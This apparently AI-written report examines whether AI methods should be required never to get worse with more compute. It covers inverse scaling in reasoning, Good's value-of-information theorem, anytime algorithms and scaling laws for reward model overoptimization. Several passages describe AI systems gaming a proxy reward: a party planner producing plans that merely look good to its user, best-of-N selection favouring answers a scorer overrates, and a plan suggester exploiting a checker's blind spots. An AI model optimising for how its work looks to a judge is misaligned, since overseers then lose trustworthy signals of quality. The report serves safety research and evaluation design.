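# Monotonicity in compute as a safety requirement for AI systems

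## What the requirement says and why people propose it

Monotonicity in compute is a proposed requirement that would allow an AI method to be deployed only if giving it more compute, data or search never makes it worse. The term comes from mathematics, where a function is monotone if raising its input never lowers its output. Here the input is the amount of compute, data or search, and the output is a chosen measure of how good or safe the method's answers are.

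A practical reason for the rule is that it keeps test results useful when a system is later given more compute. Suppose someone tests and approves a system at one compute setting, and the setting is later raised because computing has become cheaper or a customer wants better answers. If the method is monotone, the score at the tested setting is the minimum for every higher setting. Without monotonicity, the test provides little evidence about higher settings.

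Many AI products now let users control how much the model reasons before it answers. A user who doubts an answer may turn the control up and ask again, and sometimes the new answer is worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this effect with a simple counting question. The prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds as many as five pieces of irrelevant arithmetic or probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The right answer is always two. Claude Opus 4, a leading Anthropic model at the time, got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% right when it reasoned at length. Researchers call a fall in performance as models or budgets grow "inverse scaling". They usually call it "overthinking" when performance falls as the reasoning gets longer.

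Gema and colleagues designed these questions to make models fail. On standard arithmetic problem sets, the models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's o3 even improved with a larger reasoning budget on a version of the counting task that used Python snippets as the distraction. Whether more reasoning breaches the requirement therefore depends on the task and the model, and a user choosing the reasoning budget can't tell beforehand whether it will.

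The companies that sell these controls don't promise that higher settings always give better results. Anthropic warns in its developer guide, *Effort*, that the top setting on Claude Opus 4.7 can lead to overthinking on some structured-output or less demanding tasks. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, it says only that gains above the `high` setting are uneven and depend on the task. OpenAI tells developers that higher effort gives higher-quality responses, but advises them to use its second-highest setting only where their own tests show a clear benefit. That advice is about delay and cost rather than a decline in quality.

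### What an operator can turn up

In this report, a resource is anything a method can use more of, and a budget is the amount of one resource it may use. Developers use some resources to build a system, before anyone else uses it. They build a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. They can choose to use more parameters, more text or more adjustment steps, all of which take more training compute.

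Other resources apply at run time, when someone asks a question. The operator can sample many answers and keep one. In a game or a planning problem, the program can search further ahead through the possible moves. The model can also write out more intermediate reasoning before it answers, and developers measure the length of that reasoning in tokens (fragments of words). A method can be monotone in one of these resources and fail badly in another.

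Whatever the resource, the system uses it to increase some score. The true reward is what people want from an answer. Nobody can compute that directly, so developers use a proxy reward instead, often the output of a second model trained to predict human ratings. The simplest way to use compute to increase a proxy reward is best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. At N = 1, this is the same as using the ordinary model.

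To compare best-of-N with further training, researchers need a measure of how far each has moved the model from where it started. They use KL divergence. Take an output y of the optimised model, divide its probability under that model, π(y), by its probability under the starting model, π₀(y), take the logarithm, and average over the optimised model's outputs:

KL(π‖π₀) = E[ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

The unit is the nat, and zero means nothing has changed. If training makes a model always give an answer it used to give one time in a hundred, the model has moved ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

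### Why more should not hurt

Intuitively, extra information can't harm a sensible agent, because the agent can ignore what it doesn't need. The statistician I. J. Good turned this intuition into a theorem in 1967, in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof in an unpublished note (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

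The proof is short. An agent must choose one act from several. It has a probability P(Hᵢ) for each hypothesis about the world, and a utility uᵢⱼ for taking act j if hypothesis i is true. Before choosing, it may make a free observation with several possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. For act j and outcome k, define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The term f(j, k) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases where the observation is Eₖ. An agent that chooses without looking must pick one act for all outcomes, so its highest possible expected utility is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each outcome, so its expected utility is Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). Looking first can't lower expected utility, because the agent can still choose the same act every time. It raises expected utility whenever some possible outcome would make the agent's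 original choice a mistake.

This guarantee is about expected value, so single cases can still go badly. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example. The weather is sunny, windy or rainy, each equally likely as far as you know. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so you stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so you go out, and it turns out to be windy. You get 6, but without the information you would have stayed in and got 8. Over all three kinds of weather, though, someone who checks for rain first gets 14, 6 or 8, an average of about 9.3, compared with 8 for never checking. A rule modelled on Good's theorem would therefore protect the average over many tasks, but not every answer.

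A program that reasons for longer learns no new facts about the world, so the argument about free evidence doesn't directly apply to compute. Pettigrew extends it using an idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who treated reasoning as ruling out possibilities that logic excludes but the reasoner hasn't yet excluded. For example, a student wonders whether a formula with a four-row truth table is always true. The final column could come out in sixteen ways, so he starts with a credence of 1/16 that all four entries are "true". As he works out each row and finds it true, his credence rises to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. Each finished row changes his credence as an observation would, so free reasoning, like free evidence, should not hurt on average.

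The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must maximise expected utility and update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. What it learns must be true, and its possible observations must not overlap. The theorem fails under some rival theories of rational choice, including Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory.

Pettigrew shows what can happen without that last condition. Four possible worlds, numbered 1 to 4, are arranged in a ring. The agent receives true evidence that narrows the possibilities to three, the actual world and its two neighbours. It can then bet on odd, bet on even, or decline. The neighbours of an odd number are both even, and vice versa, so the evidence always favours the wrong answer by two to one. The agent bets on that answer and loses 6 every time, when it would have lost nothing by declining.

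### Three ways the expectation fails

Good's agent pursues its own true utility, makes no false inferences and handles its evidence perfectly. Nobody has shown that any deployed AI system has these properties, and real systems fall short in at least three ways.

Extra compute can make a system's results worse by helping it optimise the wrong target. In *Scalable AI control*, Paul Christiano imagines a system that plans parties and earns its reward from the user's approval. Once it is better at planning parties than the user is at judging plans, it has to produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not the parties would be any good. While the planner is weak, approval and quality probably rise together, since making a better plan is also the easiest way to get a better rating. Past some point the two can diverge, and further optimisation raises the proxy reward (approval) while the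 true reward (the quality of the party) falls. That range is called overoptimization.

Selection can favour errors even when the score is nearly always right. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets the top mark because of a quirk in the scorer, which judges all other answers correctly and gives them lower marks. The quirk hardly matters for a single sampled answer, but best-of-10 returns a worthless answer about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, best-of-1,000 about 63%, and best-of-5,000 almost always. The best of the other answers also improves as the number of samples grows, so true quality can rise for a while before it collapses. These numbers are invented, but choosing the highest-scoring answer generally favours answers that the scorer overrates.

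A model's reasoning can be unstable even without a scorer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off models' written reasoning after each step and made them answer immediately. If reasoning were monotone, a model that reached a correct answer would keep it. But on questions that mix images and text, the model reached the right answer and then finished with a wrong one in 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. Some of the early right answers must have been lucky guesses, but the lower multiple-choice figure is evidence against luck as the main explanation, because guessing correctly is easier on those questions.

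The effect on overall accuracy depends a good deal on how one measures it. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right, yet the accuracy of one model, R1-32B, fell by only 0.9 percentage points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports much larger average losses, of 5.6 to 13.4 points across six models, but it measures the loss from each reasoning trace's best stopping point, and no operator can stop every trace there without already knowing the answers.

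### Where the rule comes from

Alignment researchers worried about this before reasoning models existed. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) called for AI designs that keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capabilities change. He distinguished three cases.

- **Scaling up.** The design must not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. To check this, imagine that the system really did maximise whatever it is optimising for, and ask what would happen.
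- **Scaling down.** The design must not depend on the system being strong enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that acts only as its predicted humans would approve. With perfect predictions that works. With poor ones the errors multiply as the design stacks predicted humans on top of each other, and the system can end up pursuing something close to random.
- **Relative scale.** The design must not depend on its parts being equally strong. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, a stronger suggester may find the plans that exploit the checker's blind spots.

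The monotonicity rule is closest to the demand about scaling up, but it refers to compute budgets, which operators can set directly, instead of capability. It doesn't address scaling down, because a monotone method can perform very badly at small budgets as long as larger ones don't make it worse. A method with a suggester and a checker might improve when both budgets rise together but get worse when only the suggester's rises, so the rule has to specify which increases count. In a comment under the post, adamShimi doubted that relative scale was as fundamental as the other two cases, because designers often train both parts in the same way.

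Garrabrant allowed that people might "bite the bullet" and build a general AI that is not robust to scale, but in that case "we should at least realize that we are doing that". He also thought people might have to rely on such systems and take care not to push them too far. For compute, that means setting a cap, which is the obvious alternative to a monotonicity requirement. He was worried because he expected capabilities to grow by large amounts very quickly, which leaves little time to notice that a cap is about to fail.

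*The Sweet Lesson* turns the same concern into a research goal. Its title is a response to Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit growing compute tend to beat methods built on human insight. According to the post, it follows that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute too. Its examples include models that reason about safety rules before answering, debate between AI systems, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, and red-team exercises that estimate the risk of sabotage more reliably the longer they run. The post proposes that these procedures should be safe in their ideal limits, and that researchers should use experiments to check whether the theory's conditions hold in practice. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* makes the related argument that researchers should work on the safety problems that greater capability won't reduce by itself.

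A method can improve with compute overall and still get worse at some budgets. If it scores 60, 75, 65 and 90 at four rising budgets, it breaks the monotonicity rule at the third, which may be where an operator stops. An asymptotic guarantee, which covers only performance in the limit, allows any number of such dips. A method could also, in principle, satisfy the rule perfectly but stop improving. An example is Christiano's car that learns to drive by copying a human expert. However good the learning gets, the car will never drive much better than the expert, and it will copy the expert's slow reaction to brake lights. Christiano counts such a method as a failure because it falls behind as AI improves.

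Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback improves with more compute depends on how the compute is used. The method trains a model against a learned proxy reward. One commenter under *The Sweet Lesson* offered it as another method that improves with compute, but also explained that optimising against the proxy eventually lowers the true reward, while a larger reward model narrows the gap between the two.

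Another reader asked, half joking, whether "scalable" alignment had always meant this. The post's author replied that "scalable oversight" is about extending human-level supervision to systems beyond human level, which need not be the same as reliably turning compute into alignment. The author granted that techniques such as debate often improve with compute, but said researchers had hoped for this without making it an explicit constraint.

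The reader still had a point, because Christiano had already defined scalable approaches as those that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. He included faster computers in the kinds of progress they should handle. He also insisted that "scalable" has meaning only relative to a particular kind of progress, since AI doesn't advance along a single scale of capability. Similarly, a monotonicity rule must name the resource being increased, because "more compute" alone is too vague to test.

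## Writing the requirement: what must not fall, in which resource, and how strictly

The requirement is that Q(b′) ≥ Q(b) whenever b′ > b, where Q(b) is the quality or safety of a method's results at budget b. The drafter has to decide what Q measures, which resource b measures, and whether the inequality must hold for every answer or only on average. These decisions can change whether a system passes.

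### What must not fall

Task accuracy is the easiest measure to use, because benchmarks come with answer keys, but higher accuracy isn't always safer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated cyber-attacks, one of them a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular skill from the operator. The models would pass a rule that accuracy must not fall, even though each increase in budget made them more dangerous to a company whose network is the target.

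The same problem arises without misuse if the system itself has a harmful aim. Expected harm is roughly the chance that the system attempts something harmful, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage. Extra compute tends to raise the chance of success, so the method gets safer only if the chance of an attempt falls enough to offset that increase.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in September 2026, was both better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more likely to refuse them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test report by the security company Irregular, found that the average success rate on a set of complete attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. This example compares two models rather than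 one model at two compute budgets, but the measures conflict in the same way.

We can roughly combine them by assuming that refusal and success are independent and ignoring that the two companies used different tasks. For a single attempt, the chance of getting help and then succeeding is 0.41 × 0.27, or 11%, with the old model and 0.085 × 0.59, or 5%, with Astra. If an attacker can try ten jailbreaks, each with an independent chance of working, the old model helps at least once 99.5% of the time and Astra 59% of the time, so the chances of a successful attack rise to 27% and 35%. On these assumptions, Astra is safer against a casual attacker but more dangerous against a persistent one. The calculation leaves out OpenAI's monitoring of risky accounts, which could catch someone who keeps trying.

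A requirement that uses the rate of harm as its measure should also include a measure of usefulness, since a system that refuses every request does no harm at any budget. True reward covers both harm and usefulness, but people must judge a sample of answers to measure it. A system that is overoptimizing would pass a requirement based on the proxy reward.

Some measures can't fall. AISI plots cumulative success rates, which count an attempt as a success from the moment it succeeds, so the curve can only stay level or rise. Another common score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k answers is right, so adding answers can't lower it. Both are reasonable ways to find out what a model might manage, but they can't serve as evidence that the one answer a user receives doesn't get worse.

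### Harm per output or harm in total

If each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful output among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each output independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output among n outputs rises with n and approaches 1 for any p above zero. When p is 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 10% over 10,000 outputs, 63% over 100,000 and nearly 100% over a million. To hold the chance at 10% while the number of outputs grows tenfold, a developer has to cut p to about a tenth of its previous value. A rule that the chance of at least one harmful output must never rise with use would therefore ban every system with a nonzero rate of harmful outputs.

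*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks and a second model to judge whether each answer was harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B on single answers but ended ten points lower, at 63.9%, a difference that testing one answer per request would not reveal.

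The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Olmo's figure is low, so this judge probably errs less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

Real requests also differ in how likely they are to draw out a bad answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own probability pᵢ and define three measures of risk:

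- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when each request gets one answer, or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).
- Worst-query risk is the largest pᵢ among the n requests.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose pᵢ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Adding requests can only raise aggregate risk and worst-query risk. Behaviour frequency and the average rate of harm per output don't rise merely because people use the system more, so they fit a monotonicity rule better. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, though, the total is what matters, so the sensible rule is a cap on aggregate risk at the planned volume of use.

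The drafter also needs to say what counts as an output. Best-of-N may sample 10,000 answers, but the user sees only one. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, may take 10,000 actions on a single long task, and each of them can do damage. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 risk of harm, the chance of harm during that task is about 10%, and it rises with the length of the run even if no individual action becomes riskier.

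### Which resource, and what stays fixed

A higher score at a larger budget proves little if something else changed too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores on seven benchmarks rose with run-time compute, by widely varying amounts, but also depended on the rules of the test. Letting models submit more than one answer improved results on all five benchmarks in the main set. Telling a model whether its submission was right helped most where it could then keep searching. If a developer raises the token budget tenfold and also allows ten submissions instead of one, the extra submissions could hide a decline in the quality of each answer. The requirement should therefore state that the model, its instructions and tools, the number of submissions, the feedback it gets and the scoring method must stay fixed.

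Even a fixed number of tokens leaves a choice open. As AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains, an operator can spend the same compute on one long attempt or on several short ones. Let r be the reasoning length of each attempt and N the number of attempts. If quality never falls when either one rises alone, it can't fall when both rise:

Q(r′, N′) ≥ Q(r, N′) ≥ Q(r, N)

A method can be monotone in both tokens per attempt and number of attempts and still get worse when a developer trades one for the other. For example, going from 100 attempts of 1,000 tokens to 20 attempts of 10,000 tokens doubles the total compute but cuts the number of attempts by four fifths. "Never worse with more total compute" is therefore a stricter requirement than monotonicity in each resource, and a developer who wants to meet it has to fix in advance how the method divides its compute.

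Computing time needs special care because waiting has a cost of its own. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, imagined a program that advises on a patient in intensive care who is struggling to breathe. The longer the program runs, the more precisely it estimates the probability of a particular condition. Meanwhile the patient gets worse, so the value of the advice rises, peaks and then falls. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, write the simplest version of this as

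U(q, t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t)

where U_I is the value of an answer of quality q and U_C is the cost of having waited until time t. A rule about U would fail almost any program that an operator leaves running for too long. A rule about q is about the method itself, and a separate deadline can deal with the delay.

### How strictly

One common version of the rule requires that average quality over a set of tasks doesn't fall. Another requires that quality doesn't fall on, say, 99% of tasks. Neither implies the other, though the second sounds stricter. If scores on 1% of tasks fall from 100 to 0 and the rest stay the same, the 99% rule holds but the average drops by a point. If 30% of tasks get slightly worse and the rest get much better, the average rises but the 99% rule fails. The strictest version allows no decline on any task.

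An average score can rise while scores on some tasks fall. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even though their average scores were higher. AISI was comparing different models, but a change of compute budget could produce the same pattern. A rule about the average doesn't protect a customer who uses a system for only one kind of task.

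A rule that covers every case also has to allow for luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at both a small and a large budget. If someone runs it once at each, the small run succeeds and the large one fails a quarter of the time, although the budget made no difference. Even if the larger budget raises the chance to 60%, the same result occurs 20% of the time. For methods that involve random sampling, the drafter should compare the probability of success on each task instead of the results of single runs.

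Next comes the choice of which budgets to compare. If quality never falls between one budget and the next, it never falls between any two, so for an exact rule it makes no difference whether the drafter compares neighbours or all pairs. (Learning theorists make a related distinction between local and global monotonicity as training sets grow.) In practice drafters need some tolerance, because measured scores carry sampling error, and with a tolerance the choice matters a good deal. A method that may lose one point at each doubling can lose ten points over ten doublings. The remedy is to compare each score with the best score at any smaller budget:

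Q(b) ≥ max Q(b′) − ε, taken over all b′ < b

Here ε is the tolerance. A method that meets this condition can never fall more than ε below its earlier best, however many steps it takes.

Researchers who train models to reason under varying limits often aim for something weaker than monotonicity. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) describes training for the highest expected reward averaged over all token budgets. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) scores models by an "Anytime Index", which is essentially the area under the curve of quality against budget. Both reward a model for getting good answers early, but they allow quality to fall as the budget grows. A model that scores 50, 90, 60 and 80 at four rising budgets averages 70, so it beats a monotone model that scores 50, 60, 70 and 80 and averages 65, even though its score drops at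 the third budget.

### Floors and limits

Monotonicity is easy to confuse with two other guarantees. A floor guarantee keeps quality above a fixed level at every large budget. An asymptotic guarantee ensures convergence to the best result. *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989) listed monotonicity and this convergence as separate, desirable properties.

The invented scores below show that a system can meet one of these promises and break another. The floor is a score of at least 70 at every budget of 10 or more, and the asymptotic guarantee is that the score approaches 95 as the budget grows.

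| Method | Budget 1 | Budget 10 | Budget 100 | Budget 1,000 | As the budget grows without limit | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 55 | 58 | approaches 60 | monotone |
| B | 60 | 88 | 75 | 82 | moves between 72 and 85 | floor |
| C | 60 | 80 | 30 | 65 | approaches 95 | asymptotic |
| D | 60 | 72 | 85 | 92 | approaches 95 | all three |

Method A doesn't get worse with more compute, but it never performs well. Method B is probably the better product, although someone who saw it score 88 at budget 10 would be disappointed by its score at budget 100, where they can rely only on the floor of 70. Method C has the best limit of the three flawed methods, but it is the most dangerous to give more compute. A score that approaches 95 must stay above 70 from some budget onwards, but the asymptotic guarantee doesn't specify that budget.

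In research on sampling many answers, the term "scaling-monotonic" refers to a floor guarantee, despite its name. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) introduced the term for a method whose guarantee still holds as the number of samples grows. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defined it formally in terms of regret, the expected shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible answer. The definition holds the prompt and the model's chance of producing the best answer fixed. It requires that for any target δ, however small, there are a number of samples N₀ and a reward-model error ε₀ such that regret stays below δ whenever the method uses at least N₀ samples and the reward model's error is at most ε₀.

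This definition allows quality to rise and fall as the number of samples grows, as long as regret stays below the target δ. With δ at 0.1, regret could rise from 0.02 to 0.08. Di and colleagues also say the property ensures that performance doesn't degrade with more samples, which is more than their definition requires. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the reward model. If the model's error is fixed, there may be targets that no number of samples is guaranteed to reach.

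### Keeping the best answer so far

Meeting even the strictest version of the rule looks easy at first. A method can always ignore extra budget. If it stops at some fixed amount of compute and leaves the rest unused, its results can't get worse as the allowance grows. That version never improves either, but a small change fixes this. Let the method keep its earlier answers, compare each new one with the best so far, and return the better of the two. Its quality at budget b is then

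Q*(b) = max Q(b′), taken over all b′ ≤ b

A running maximum can't fall, so scores of 60, 75, 65 and 90 become 60, 75, 75 and 90. The guarantee holds for every task and every pair of budgets, with no tolerance needed. The reasoning resembles Good's argument about free evidence, in which the agent can always fall back on the choice it would have made without looking.

Computer scientists have built programs this way since the 1980s. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered a robot that must identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the time the robot has to analyse each image varies widely. Dean and Boddy wanted programs, which they named anytime algorithms, that could be paused and resumed with little overhead, would return an answer whenever they were stopped, and would give answers that improved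 with time "in some well-behaved manner". Their basic analysis assumed that usefulness never falls as the program deliberates. They then relaxed this assumption, because the world can change while the robot is thinking and make its observations out of date.

Shlomo Zilberstein's survey *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) lists seven properties that such a program should have:

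- measurable quality: someone can determine precisely how good a result is;
- recognisable quality: the program can easily determine this itself while it runs;
- monotonicity: quality never falls as time or the quality of the input increases;
- consistency: the quality of a result goes with the time spent and the quality of the input, so that it is predictable;
- diminishing returns: improvements are largest early on;
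- interruptibility: the program can stop at any time and give some answer;
- preemptibility: someone can suspend and resume it at little cost.

Zilberstein pointed out that a program that can recognise the quality of its results can ensure monotonicity by returning the best result it has found instead of the latest one.

Route planning is a good case, because a program can add up the cost of any route it finds. In *Triangle Search*, Lemons, Ruml and colleagues (2023) describe a planner that stores its best solution and replaces it only when it finds one with a lower cost. They could have ordered the planner's search so that widening it never led to a worse solution, but they chose an ordering without that property because it tended to perform better. The planner's answer still never gets worse, because the planner keeps the stored solution until it finds a better one.

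Comparing two results is also easier than grading either one. Svegliato and colleagues would ideally measure quality as the cost of the optimal solution divided by the cost of the current one, but the optimal cost is often unknown while the program is running. The program can keep the best result without knowing the optimal cost, because it only has to know which of two routes has the lower cost.

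In 1991, Stuart Russell and Zilberstein distinguished interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped at any time, from contract algorithms, which must know their budget in advance. A language model with an effort setting is closer to a contract algorithm, because the user picks the setting before the model starts. A high-effort run needn't contain the answer that a low-effort run would have given, so to keep the best answer, the operator has to run the smaller budgets as well. Running budgets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to b uses less than 2b in total, so the extra runs at most double the compute, not counting the compute needed to compare the answers.

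### Recognising the better answer

The strictness of the rule determines whether the system must be able to recognise the better answer. If the rule concerns only average quality, that quality just has to be measurable. A developer can test the method at several budgets on tasks with known answers, find where the average peaks, and make the method stop at that budget. Nobody has to judge individual answers in use, provided the new tasks resemble the test tasks. If the rule applies to every single case, quality must be recognisable, so the system must be able to pick the better of two answers to a question nobody has yet solved.

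An imperfect judge can still protect the average. Suppose a larger budget turns wrong answers into right ones on a share g of tasks, and right answers into wrong ones on a share l. A judge sees both answers and picks the right one with probability a whenever exactly one of them is right. Compared with always using the smaller budget, accuracy changes by

a·g − (1 − a)·l

The net change in accuracy is zero or more when the judge's accuracy a is at least l/(g + l), where g is the share of tasks the larger budget fixes and l is the share it spoils. If the larger budget fixes 2% of tasks and spoils 6%, the judge has to be right at least 75% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time turns a net loss of 4 points into a net gain of 1.2. But it still lets through a tenth of the spoiled answers, so a requirement that covers every task would need a judge that never picks the wrong answer.

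Some kinds of work have judges that good. A program can run tests on code, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof. AISI found that extra compute helped agents most where they could check their own work this way, and little where feedback was weak or absent. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

When an agent's actions can't be undone, keeping the best option works only if the system can compare the options in advance, perhaps in a simulation. Someone can discard the worse of two essays after reading both, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and choose a better option.

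For most open-ended questions, the available judge is another learned model, and its score is a proxy reward. Keeping the highest-scoring answer guarantees only that the proxy never falls. The value of a in the calculation above can also fall as the budget grows, because choosing among more answers favours those the judge overrates. A judge that is accurate enough at a small budget may therefore stop being so as the budget increases.

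## Training harder against a learned reward

Developers can also train a model on a proxy reward, rather than only using the proxy to pick the best of several finished answers. The model answers a prompt, the proxy scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resource here is the number of optimisation steps. Each step changes the model, so a long run can produce kinds of answers that were absent from the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores for these answers may be unreliable.

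### Replacing the human judges

Finding out when such training starts to do harm requires measuring the true reward at many points during a run, and paying people to grade that many answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, and called it the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained a language model against the proxies and recorded both scores. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and later fell.

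In real training, human labellers sometimes prefer answers that only look right, a further source of error that this experiment leaves out. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models' scores may be correlated with each other, so a proxy could match a gold model more closely than it would match human judgments.

An inaccurate proxy doesn't have to cause a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves. Among answers whose proxy score is x points above average, the gold reward is then above average by

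x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, every extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but keeps rising. This can't explain why the measured gold reward fell, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

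### Finding the peak

One formula fitted the gold reward closely in the reinforcement learning runs:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the improvement over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. Researchers estimate α and β from the runs. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors reduce those gains sooner. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

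The slope of R is α − β − β ln d. It is positive at first and reaches zero at the peak, where

d = exp(α/β − 1)

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, where the KL divergence, d², is about 20 nats. The gain returns to zero when ln d = α/β = 2.5, at about 148 nats. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the initial model.

| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 | 200 |
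|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The formula also shows how much gain is lost by stopping at the wrong point. A run that stops at c times the peak's value of d keeps a fraction c(1 − ln c) of the maximum gain, whatever the values of α and β. That fraction is 85% at half the peak distance, 61% at twice the distance, and zero at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Under these assumptions, a run about 2.7 times too long ends with no gain, and a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should stop on the early side.

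A small error in estimating β can lead a developer to train far past the peak. If β is 0.4 but the developer estimates 0.3, they will expect the peak at 106 nats instead of 20. Training to 106 nats would keep only 38% of the gain available at the true peak.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, while α hardly changed, so their peaks came later and were higher. Training the proxies on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If that held more widely, developers could set a KL cap using a small model and apply it to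 a large one, but two sizes are weak evidence that it does.

### Attempts to remove the peak

A common safeguard is to subtract from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, runs with this penalty reached the same gold reward at a given KL divergence as runs without it, but settled closer to the starting model. The researchers caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If the result holds, a penalty can make training monotone in the number of steps, because extra steps eventually change nothing, but only if the penalty is strong enough to halt the run before gold reward peaks. Choosing that strength takes the same knowledge as choosing a good stopping point.

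Another approach is to collect fresh labels during training and build a new proxy from them. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and every stage follows the same law. Adding up the stages gives

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak is k times as far away and k times as high. With four stages, the example's peak moves from 20 nats to about 321, and the gain there rises from 1.8 to 7.2. This assumes that every new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues offered as a simplification. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the proxy slows overoptimization, but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

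Some developers drop the separate reward model. Direct methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. These methods have no separate proxy to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct methods and seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With loose constraints, the models performed best after about a quarter of a pass through the data.

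Gao's formula fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic curve in d did about as well. One exception was the largest model, which showed little or no decline when Rafailov and colleagues trained it with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of pushing them ever further apart.

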